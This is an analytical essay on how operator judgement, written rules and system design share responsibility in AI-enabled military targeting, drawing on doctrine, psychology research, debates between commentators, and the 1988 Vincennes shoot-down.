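# Operator judgement and written rules in the use of AI-enabled weapons

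## How people and written rules share the decision to attack

An AI-enabled weapon uses software to find, classify, rank or attack targets, either in the weapon itself or in the targeting process that directs it. The software works alongside people such as analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots. They work under written rules: the law of war, their military's own orders on the use of force, and the reviews required before a weapon or strike can go ahead. Attacks often hit their intended targets, but sometimes they kill civilians or friendly troops, or a real threat gets through. The difference could come from the skill and values of the people, the rules, or the way engineers and commanders have built the system and the organisation around it. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and the fixes compete for the same money and time.

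At talks in Geneva in March 2026 on weapons that attack without an operator's approval, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The US delegation rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In the US view, no single threshold can suit both a ship's defence against drones and a munition circling over a city. Mako and Al-Thani warn that a flexible standard can become a formality when machines generate very large numbers of targets.

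The speed of attacks intensifies the disagreement. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* converts to roughly 86 seconds per decision. That figure is the average time between strikes. It doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because staffs can work on many targets at once and prepare some of them long before a war. The concern about speed is still fair. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to authenticate it.

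### One target, from record to strike

Take an imaginary warehouse on the edge of a town, where an enemy army stores rockets. Its route through the American system is public in some detail, thanks to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual for targeting by forces of more than one service. (Other countries may divide the work differently, and in practice the steps overlap.)

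Before anyone has heard of the warehouse, the commander of the operation sets the aims, the priorities among targets, and who may approve what. An intelligence analyst then notices lorries delivering rockets to the warehouse and opens an electronic folder on it, with its location, its function, the evidence and any legal notes. An imagery analyst studies pictures of the warehouse and the buildings around it to judge what each is for. Another specialist measures the exact coordinates a guided bomb will need.

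Staff now do much of this early work with software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that scan satellite and drone footage and put a yellow box around possible targets. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform of this kind, drew on 179 data sources at one command in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project behind it, says that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. People are still responsible for checking the models' labels.

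*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* points out that commanders and lawyers rely heavily on intelligence assessments to decide whether an attack is lawful, and can take on the analysts' mistakes and biases without noticing. If an assessment says a warehouse holds rockets, but the rockets left last year and a family business moved in, a lawyer can reason flawlessly from facts that are no longer true. Software moves more of the decision to the intelligence stage. A March 2026 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog argues that such systems shape what decision-makers can anticipate and compare before anyone uses force.

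A targeteer, the specialist who ties targets to the commander's aims, now puts the warehouse forward. The doctrine includes an optional check called vetting, in which intelligence agencies help to confirm what the building is really used for. The commander orders it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. This limit is sensible, but it leaves a gap, because a commander who does not doubt a record has no reason to order vetting. In the next step, validation, a board tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, with advice from military lawyers. According to War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answer whether it should.

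Weapons specialists then choose a bomb and a fuse, and trained analysts estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Software can rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. The commander approves, amends or rejects the list of targets. The operator, in this case a pilot, then confirms the identification and releases the weapon. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage.

If the rockets are on a lorry that will be gone in ten minutes, the force switches to dynamic targeting, a faster, compressed version of the same steps. The same general standards of diligence apply, but staff may describe the target in less detail. A single aircraft with its own sensors and missiles can carry out nearly the whole sequence, which leaves the operator to make checks that many other people would otherwise have made.

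Software narrows the gap between the two routes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in a US Army corps used a software platform to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The comparison shows a large saving in labour, but without the smaller team's error rate, it does not establish that rigour was maintained.

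### What the rules settle and what they leave open

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, puts three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Precaution means taking care to avoid harming civilians, which includes target verification, or checking before an attack that the target is what the records say it is. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The central text on precaution is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" the target (quoted in Queguiner). The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own instructions impose a similar duty.

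How much that sentence requires depends on the word "feasible." The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced, defines it as what is practicable given the information reasonably available at the time, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. The duty therefore varies with circumstances. It should also grow as technology improves, since a cross-check of records that once took a week is hard to call infeasible when software can do it in seconds.

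The term "excessive" is even less precise. No treaty specifies how much harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in an attack on, for example, a rocket store. The law also doesn't quantify how sure an attacker must be, though Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe a habit among lawyers of imagining a single fixed threshold. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI likewise turns these open terms into something more mechanical, and *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* traces the urge to quantify back to the Vietnam War. At least on paper, American doctrine forbids commanders to decide by a numerical process alone when a strike may kill civilians.

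Other rules do set specific requirements. Under the 2015 instruction, staff keep a no-strike list of protected places, with hospitals, schools, religious sites and refugee camps in the most sensitive category. They must check every target against the latest version of the list before an attack. Imagery used to estimate damage should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver. An auditor could check afterwards whether staff followed these rules, which is a large part of their appeal.

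People still have to use judgement in applying the list. A school loses its protection if an enemy uses it to store arms. A hospital can too, but only after a warning and, where appropriate, reasonable time to comply. The regional commander or a delegate normally decides whether a site has lost its protection and must record the date and the reason, but the instruction makes exceptions for urgent targets with confirmed military use and for troops under fire. The list also covers only the places entered in it, so a clinic missing from the database is still protected by law but lacks the practical protection of being listed.

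Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. They can be stricter than the law, and they often specify who decides. Under the 2015 instruction, a commander's orders could include a cut-off number for expected civilian deaths. If the estimate for a strike exceeded that number, the decision went to the defence secretary or the president. The Pentagon dropped the number from its doctrine in 2018, and maintains that its estimates are rigorous enough without one. Sarah Holewinski, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, argued in Defense Daily that commanders need some such number to force a discussion of acceptable harm. She has a point, since even a crude number can be useful if it only prompts that discussion.

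Allies sometimes disagree about how firm a rule should be. NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), the alliance's targeting doctrine, tells planners choosing between similarly valuable targets to pick the one with the least risk to civilians. The United States entered a reservation to that wording.

Lawyers must review new weapons long before any strike, and Pentagon Directive 3000.09 also requires senior-level approval for some autonomous ones. The Pentagon's broader guidance on AI is less strict. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported what officials on ten AI projects had told it. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for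 "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence of neglect. But the office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts, and the tenets can't have much effect without staff to explain them.

### Advice to a person, or a weapon on its own

A decision-support system recommends or organises targets, and a person approves the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Public debate has focused on autonomous weapons, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) complain in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision support has received comparatively little scrutiny.

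People who use an autonomous weapon exercise their judgement before it selects targets. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when missiles arrive faster than a person could track them. The commander judges that the ship needs the gun, and the operator judges when to switch it to automatic, after which the machine picks the targets. With decision support, a person judges each target, though that judgement may be worth little if the pace is too fast.

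The ICRC holds that people, not the system, must determine whether an attack is lawful, but accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that such tools can degrade the judgement that the law depends on, partly because of automation bias.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software labels the warehouse an active rocket store, and the analyst confirms the label even though a new photograph on the same screen shows market stalls in the yard. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects a machine's correct advice in favour of their own answer. For example, the software correctly warns that the warehouse has become a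 clinic, but the analyst remembers a false alarm from last week and overrides the warning. Telling operators to trust the machine less may reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

Automation bias is harder to identify in real cases. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. This was automation bias only if the analysts had evidence against the system's answer. If they had nothing to check it against, the problem was different, because more scepticism would not have told them what the ship was carrying.

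### Three explanations and a test

The explanation from people is that the outcome depends on the aptitude, training, experience and values of whoever was at the screen or in command, including how much risk they will accept to spare a stranger. The explanation from rules is that ordinary people's performance depends on the quality of their orders. The explanation from design is that the outcome depends instead on what the display shows, how old the data is, how many targets one person must clear in an hour, and whether anyone is responsible for correcting the records.

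One of these factors determined an outcome if changing that factor alone would have changed the result. For example, the analyst's judgement determined the strike on the warehouse if the strike would not have happened with a better analyst who had the same orders and the same screen.

The test needs a limit on how different the factor may be, because an all-knowing analyst or a rule against ever firing would prevent every mistake. It should compare the actual factor with one that a real force could have had that day, such as an analyst from the top of the existing pool, an order that another unit was already following, or a display that engineers had already built.

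This test seldom gives a clear answer for a single accident. Suppose the warehouse strike went wrong because the record was out of date and nobody ordered vetting. Fixing either problem would have saved the building, so both determined the outcome, and each camp can cite the case as evidence. Now suppose the photographs were old and the analyst was rushed. The analyst would not have had time to read new photographs, and extra time would have been spent studying old ones. Neither fix would have worked alone, so on a strict reading neither factor determined the outcome. That is absurd as a guide to what to fix, and it is more accurate to say that the two failed together.

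Investigators also work backwards from a known disaster, which makes the crucial clue seem more obvious than it was at the time. They need to be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind the decision. The review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 could establish what the analysts saw and what they assumed, but War on the Rocks warns that this becomes impossible when nobody can trace how a system nominates targets.

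Comparisons give better evidence of how people, rules and organisation each affect the outcome. If different operators face the same simulated attack with the same equipment and orders, differences in their results are evidence about people. If a force changes its orders while its troops and weapons stay roughly the same, the change in casualties is evidence about rules, though new orders tend to come with new commanders and a new phase of fighting. Comparing two units that have the same machine but different staffing can show something about organisation. Comparisons should also include strikes that somebody called off in time. An analyst who ignored a warning before a disaster looks less like its cause if analysts had ignored the same warning on a hundred quiet days when it was false.

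## The arguments for deciding in the moment and for deciding in advance

Two American essays from 2026 differ on when someone should decide to attack. In one, a former platoon leader wants a person to decide on the spot. In the other, a professor of management wants leaders to settle most of the decision before the fighting starts.

### Judgement on the spot

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement and its machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) nevertheless argues that people should keep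 making such decisions.

Ramos argues that AI does well where situations are orderly, repetitive and rich in data, whereas ground combat is chaotic and the enemy works hard to deceive. A child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier works out which by reading intent and behaviour, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos writes that "AI computes; it does not judge," and he thinks more data and faster chips won't close this gap because the two are different in kind. He concludes that in close combat a person must make the lethal decision, though software may inform it. He is less worried about autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

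The claim about a difference in kind is the weakest step. It fits a simple image classifier better than it fits current language models, which can take account of context. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports experiments in which people and language models both improved on a standard formula for ordering stock by reasoning about circumstances such as a seasonal change in demand. People improved on the models by doing more of this reasoning. No one in these experiments was trying to fool the model, as an enemy would, so Ramos may still be right about close combat today. But that would reflect current performance, which engineers can test and improve, rather than a permanent limit.

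Ramos's own story also does little to support the argument. Every report he had pointed the same way, so a better platoon leader with the same reports would probably have fired too. Ramos concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. When we change one factor at a time, then, the episode is evidence for better instruments.

Ramos's case does give a reason to want a person in charge even if the machine is more accurate. He told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his, so nobody had to search through a chain of engineers and officials to find out who had decided.

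### The balance fixed beforehand

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, argues for deciding in advance. His essay appeared at West Point's Modern War Institute, which also published Ramos. No targeting process can eliminate both the risk of missing a real threat and the risk of attacking a harmless target, so someone has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. Santoro thinks this decision belongs in doctrine and rules of engagement, and with leaders who answer for it politically, because operators under time pressure would each strike the balance differently.

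Santoro then criticises the last-minute override, the usual safeguard in proposals for human control. Santoro argues that operators face the same gaps in information as the system, can process far less information, and may be tired or frightened. To the objection that people pick up on context, Santoro answers that if contextual cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If a situation is too new for a model built on extensive operational data to handle, Santoro sees little reason to expect one exhausted person to do better.

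Under this scheme, operators still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a pattern of attacks that departs from what its designers expected, and step in when it does. Responsibility for a wrongful attack extends to the engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders involved. Military justice already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to these people.

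Some evidence supports his distrust of rushed overrides. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, describes research at the Wharton business school in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow faulty advice. The participants were ordinary users, not trained operators. Gupta presents the result as a warning about losing human judgement, but it is equally a reason not to rely on that judgement at the last second.

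However, Santoro only rejects the idea that an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses" can reliably correct it. His objection doesn't apply to an operator who knows more. When he says "in principle", he also leaves out how long it takes to get a soldier's knowledge into a model. A soldier may learn something useful a month before any engineer hears about it.

### The white van, with numbers

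In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers or drone crews have to decide what to do about every white van they see. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose 1,000 white vans pass through a town and 10 of them carry attackers. A detector flags 90 percent of the attackers' vans and 5 percent of the others. It therefore flags 9 vans with attackers and about 50 without, so a flagged van has about a 15 percent chance of carrying attackers. Most of the flags are wrong because harmless vans are so much more common.

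Now suppose the van is also circling the same block. In earlier tests elsewhere, 60 percent of attackers' vans did this and only 6 percent of harmless ones did, which makes circling ten times likelier for an attacker. The odds of 9 to 49.5 become 90 to 49.5, and the chance of a threat rises to about 65 percent. (This assumes that the detector doesn't already use circling as a clue. If it does, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.)

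| Vans | With attackers | Harmless | Chance of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white vans | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Flagged and circling, if circling means what it did in the tests | 5.4 | 3 | 65% |
| Flagged and circling, in a town where most vans circle | 5.4 | 29.7 | 15% |

Two operators can agree on the chance that a van is a threat and still act differently because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose one fires whenever the chance is above 50 percent and the other only when it is above 90 percent. If the chance is between those thresholds, the first attacks and the second holds fire. If a wrongful attack is *c* times as bad as a missed attacker, firing makes sense when the chance of a threat, divided by the chance of no threat, is greater than *c*. The first operator is therefore treating the two mistakes as equally bad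 (*c* = 1), while the second is treating a wrongful attack as nine times as bad (*c* = 9).

Santoro's best point is that, without a rule, whether the people in a van live depends on which of the two operators is on shift. Under a written threshold of 60 percent, both operators fire, and a commander, a lawyer or a parliament can see and challenge the value judgement behind the threshold (*c* = 1.5).

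But a rule that makes operators consistent can still make them wrong. This one makes the cautious operator attack about three harmless vans that would otherwise have driven home, while a threshold of 70 percent would have made both operators hold fire. The result also depends on how many vans carry attackers, which nobody knows well. If 5 of the 1,000 do instead of 10, the chance of a threat falls from 65 percent to about 48 percent, and under the same 60 percent rule the operators would hold fire. A good rule would also let an operator watch the van for another five minutes when there is time, which may be the best choice at 65 percent.

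Now suppose the white vans in this town are shared taxis, which circle to pick up passengers. Circling is as common among harmless vans as among attackers' vans, so it doesn't change the true chance of a threat, which is still 15 percent. The system reports 65 percent, and both operators obey the rule and fire. Only someone who knows the town would see the mistake in advance.

Santoro's monitor could eventually catch the error. The system should find about 8 vans that are both flagged and circling, but here it finds 35, so a person watching the totals would notice a problem without knowing anything about taxis. But the alerts arrive one at a time. If the force fires on each as it comes in, about seven of the first eight vans it destroys will be harmless, and the total will not yet have exceeded the expected number. An interpreter from the town could have stopped the first attack. The operator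 might not have done any better than the software, particularly if they were flying a drone from another continent and had never seen the town.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have debated the merits of experienced judgement and fixed rules since long before AI-enabled weapons existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Sixty-three studies favoured the formula, 65 showed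 no real difference and 8 favoured the clinician.

A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg helps to explain why. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, and built a separate formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. Each formula had no information that its clinician lacked, but it gave the same answer to the same case every time, which people don't do. By the same logic, a formula that copied a good platoon leader's habits might make better decisions than that leader twenty hours into a firefight.

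These results don't apply directly to targeting, because an enemy, unlike most patients, may try to defeat the formula. Kahneman and Klein say that before anyone relies on a formula, it needs the right variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make it obsolete. In the taxi town, the formula lacks the right variables. An enemy who notices that circling vans get bombed will also stop circling, which changes the conditions the formula depends on.

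Kahneman had spent his career documenting bad intuitions, and Klein had spent his studying good ones, such as those of fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment offers valid cues and the person has had a proper chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, while someone forecasting politics ten years ahead meets neither.

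They name warfare, along with poker, as an environment that has valid cues despite great uncertainty. Good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing the result. This supports Ramos, because combat experience can then teach real skill. The requirement for feedback is harder to meet. A platoon leader who has spent months in one valley learns quickly which hunches were wrong. Someone who approves strikes from a distance may never find out who was in the van, and a van that the force lets pass yields no information unless it is later used in an attack.

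Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease. A force that recorded every man killed in a van as an attacker would confirm its own rule in much the same way, and it would train its software on those records.

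Skill can vary within a single profession or process. Kahneman and Klein discuss an earlier review that listed photo interpretation among the occupations where experts do well and intelligence analysis among those where they do poorly. A targeting staff needs both kinds of expertise, and a person who correctly identifies a lorry in a photograph may be much less reliable about what the building behind it is for.

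Operators also cannot use their own confidence to tell which of their judgements are good, because people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repeats itself. This may have happened to Ramos's platoon. If the radio intercepts had already led the snipers and machine-gunners to expect the enemy, their reports added less evidence than they seemed to.

The research does count against Santoro on one point. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as part of real expertise. So when a situation is too new for the model, a skilled person may have no better answer than the model's, but may realise that nobody knows the right one and hold fire.

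### People and AI together

Ramos and Santoro both want people and machines to share the work, so the most important comparison is between a person with AI, a person alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured all three. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23. In over 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly how decision support works in targeting.

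The average combines two different results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

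Better AI hasn't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis can't establish that dividing the work caused the difference.

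In the van example, a person's approval therefore improves accuracy if that person judges vans in this town better than the system does, and probably reduces it otherwise. As systems improve, people will less often be the better judge. None of this is direct evidence about combat, and an overall accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, which a targeting rule shouldn't do.

An operator who can stop an attack but can't start one can't add to the machine's wrongful attacks. But suppose the operator vetoes half the attacks at random. On average, the force then destroys 1.5 harmless vans instead of 3, and stops 2.7 attackers instead of 5.4. Tossing a coin would give the same result, so a veto is worth having only if the operator can tell which attacks are wrongful.

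Most people who can override an algorithm may not be able to do it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. If weapon operators vary as much as judges do, an armed force that allows overrides should choose carefully which operators can make them, rather than give that power to every operator on principle.

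Giving the person different information may help as well. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in child protection in which caseworkers and an algorithm did better in combination. This may be partly because the agency had deliberately limited the algorithm to a family's history and left the current concerns to the workers. Santoro's condition doesn't cover this situation. A targeting staff could likewise have someone check each target against a source the software doesn't use, such as by phoning a unit that patrols the street, which would be more useful than looking at the same screen again.

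### Wisdom that needs practice

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, worry less about getting the next decision right than about the commanders of ten years from now. They take from Aristotle the idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and choose well when no rule settles it. Aristotle thought people acquire it through practice, much as they become brave by acting bravely. Officers who keep deferring to software form a habit of not deliberating. Ringquist and Thompson call the result moral deskilling, and think it can happen even when the software's answers are better than the officers' own.

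The obvious objection is that if the software identifies targets better than people do, ignoring it to keep officers in practice means killing civilians whom the force could have spared. Filler makes a version of this point in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, arguing that a commander who sticks with a less discriminating human process when a better AI-enabled option is available accepts avoidable harm in order to feel safe. Ringquist and Thompson partly concede this, since they say that someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

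Both sides could get much of what they want from exercises. Officers can decide hard cases without the software, compare their answers with the software's, and find out which were right, without killing anyone. Exercises also supply the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, and that real strikes often don't provide. The deskilling argument is a poor defence of having operators approve each target, because an operator who confirms a machine's targets every minute or two isn't practising deliberation.

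### The power to refuse

One argument for human involvement is that it protects against bad leaders as well as bad data. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, and has a duty to refuse one that is clearly unlawful, whereas a weapon attacks whatever its settings allow.

An unlawful strike is more likely to be stopped when more people are needed to carry it out. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that each person needed has a 10 percent chance of refusing and so stopping the strike. If the strike needs ten people, the chance that somebody stops it is about 65 percent. If it needs one, the chance is 10 percent. A platform that lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 removes most of the people who might have objected.

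The calculation is generous because it assumes that people decide independently. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that official authorisation and routine dehumanise those who carry out systematic killing as well as those they kill. If ten people share the same orders and numbing routine, the chance that at least one refuses may be closer to the chance for one person than for ten who decide independently. People also need information to refuse, and someone who sees only a set of coordinates and an approval code can't tell that a strike is unlawful.

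Some advocates of autonomous weapons argue that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or revenge, while a properly designed machine would refuse prohibited acts every time. Filler replies that this mistakes consistency for morality, and that a machine that doesn't seek revenge can't recognise mercy either. A more practical objection is that the people who control the machine's settings may give the unlawful order. A supplier can build in limits, but they may not last. Gupta recounts that the Trump administration designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safety guardrails.

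Refusal is worth protecting, but it has little to do with most of the errors in question. Nobody ordered Ramos to do anything unlawful. The hero people usually have in mind is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's warning of an American missile launch. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes him as the model for the human in the loop. But Petrov doubted a machine, which takes different knowledge from defying a commander. A force can also keep a chance of refusal without having a person approve every target, because the officer who activates an autonomous weapon can refuse to do so.

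### Judgement at several stages

A middle position holds that engineers should exercise judgement when they design a weapon, commanders when they authorise it, and operators while they run it. Filler argues that a commander who lets a system attack certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution but remains responsible for it. A navy captain is likewise responsible if the ship collides with another while the captain is asleep. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, reached a similar position by considering results. It recommended that international talks on autonomous weapons focus less on human control as a process and more on preventing mistaken attacks, using several practices together as a safety net. Santoro is closer to this view than his criticism of overrides suggests, since he keeps people involved at the beginning and end of the process.

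In the van case, the engineers would measure the detector's error rates and record where they had tested the circling cue. The commander would set the threshold, at 60 percent or some other figure, and would limit the system to places that resemble the test sites until someone had checked the cue locally. The operator or a local adviser could suspend the cue on learning about the taxis. The suspension needs to apply across the town, because overriding one attack saves only one van and the system would keep making the same mistake on other screens. A town-wide suspension would protect about 30 harmless vans.

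The drawback is that everyone can assume somebody else did the judging. The engineer trusts the commander to choose a suitable town, the commander trusts the engineer's figures, and the operator trusts them both. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which layers of computation and procedure let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own decision. A log of every step can show how a system reached an output, but a named person still has to answer for each choice, including the choice of threshold and the decision to use an old test in a new place.

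The stages also have to fail independently to be an effective safeguard. Three independent checks that each catch half of all errors would let through one error in eight. If all three rely on the same outdated record, any error that gets past the first will get past the others, so half the errors go through. A new photograph might help catch them, but a fourth person reading the same record would not.

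## Two air-defence errors: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Air-defence crews shared decisions with software long before the current wave of AI, and two of their best-documented errors involved opposite responses to it. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, although the ship's computer held data that should have made them doubt it was one. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after software reported missiles that weren't there. Ordering crews to rely more on the computer might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crews were already relying on theirs. In both systems the software followed rules that engineers had written rather than learning from data.

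### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The cruiser, USS Vincennes, carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks many targets at once and helps direct missiles at them. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

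At 9:47 by the ships' time, the radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for any aircraft coming from Iran. A sailor checked the airline timetable but didn't find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this failure partly to a dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

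An aircraft's transponder answers coded radio queries, which helps to identify the aircraft. Civilian and military aircraft both send Mode III replies, while only military aircraft send Mode II. The airliner sent only Mode III. But at 9:50 the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had to move his panel's query setting by hand, and for almost 90 seconds he had left it on the spot where he first selected the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that day also let signals travel unusually far.

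By 9:51 Captain Will Rogers's adviser on air threats had reported an incoming F-14 to the task force commander, who agreed that the ship could fire but told it to warn the aircraft first. Someone in the control room jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. One of the ship's guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the gunboats, the ship turned so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks.

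Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft come closer while the crew kept sending warnings. The airliner's pilots did not answer. They were probably busy with air traffic control, and most of the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the ship's tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was losing height. Twenty or thirty seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner about eight miles from the ship, killing everyone aboard.

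| | Aegis tapes, around launch | The ship's report that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | about 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Vertical movement | climbing | descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft | no type recorded by the sensors | F-14 |

Several of the crew remembered seeing 7,800 feet before or during the launch. Investigators traced one of these memories to a reading from 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. They never determined why the coordinator reported a descent. He may have called out the shrinking distance, which listeners took for height, or confused the two numbers himself. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress who already expect an attack misread information that doesn't fit that expectation.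 The crew's version also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the Pentagon at first described the aircraft as flying faster than it was, diving, and outside its normal air corridor.

### What Aegis identified

The Navy's investigation doesn't support the claim, made in some recent papers, that Aegis identified Iran Air 655 as a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that a person still had to do it. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, which both fitted an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes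 flew along airline routes. The labels on the track, first "assumed enemy" and then "F-14", came from the crew and their orders.

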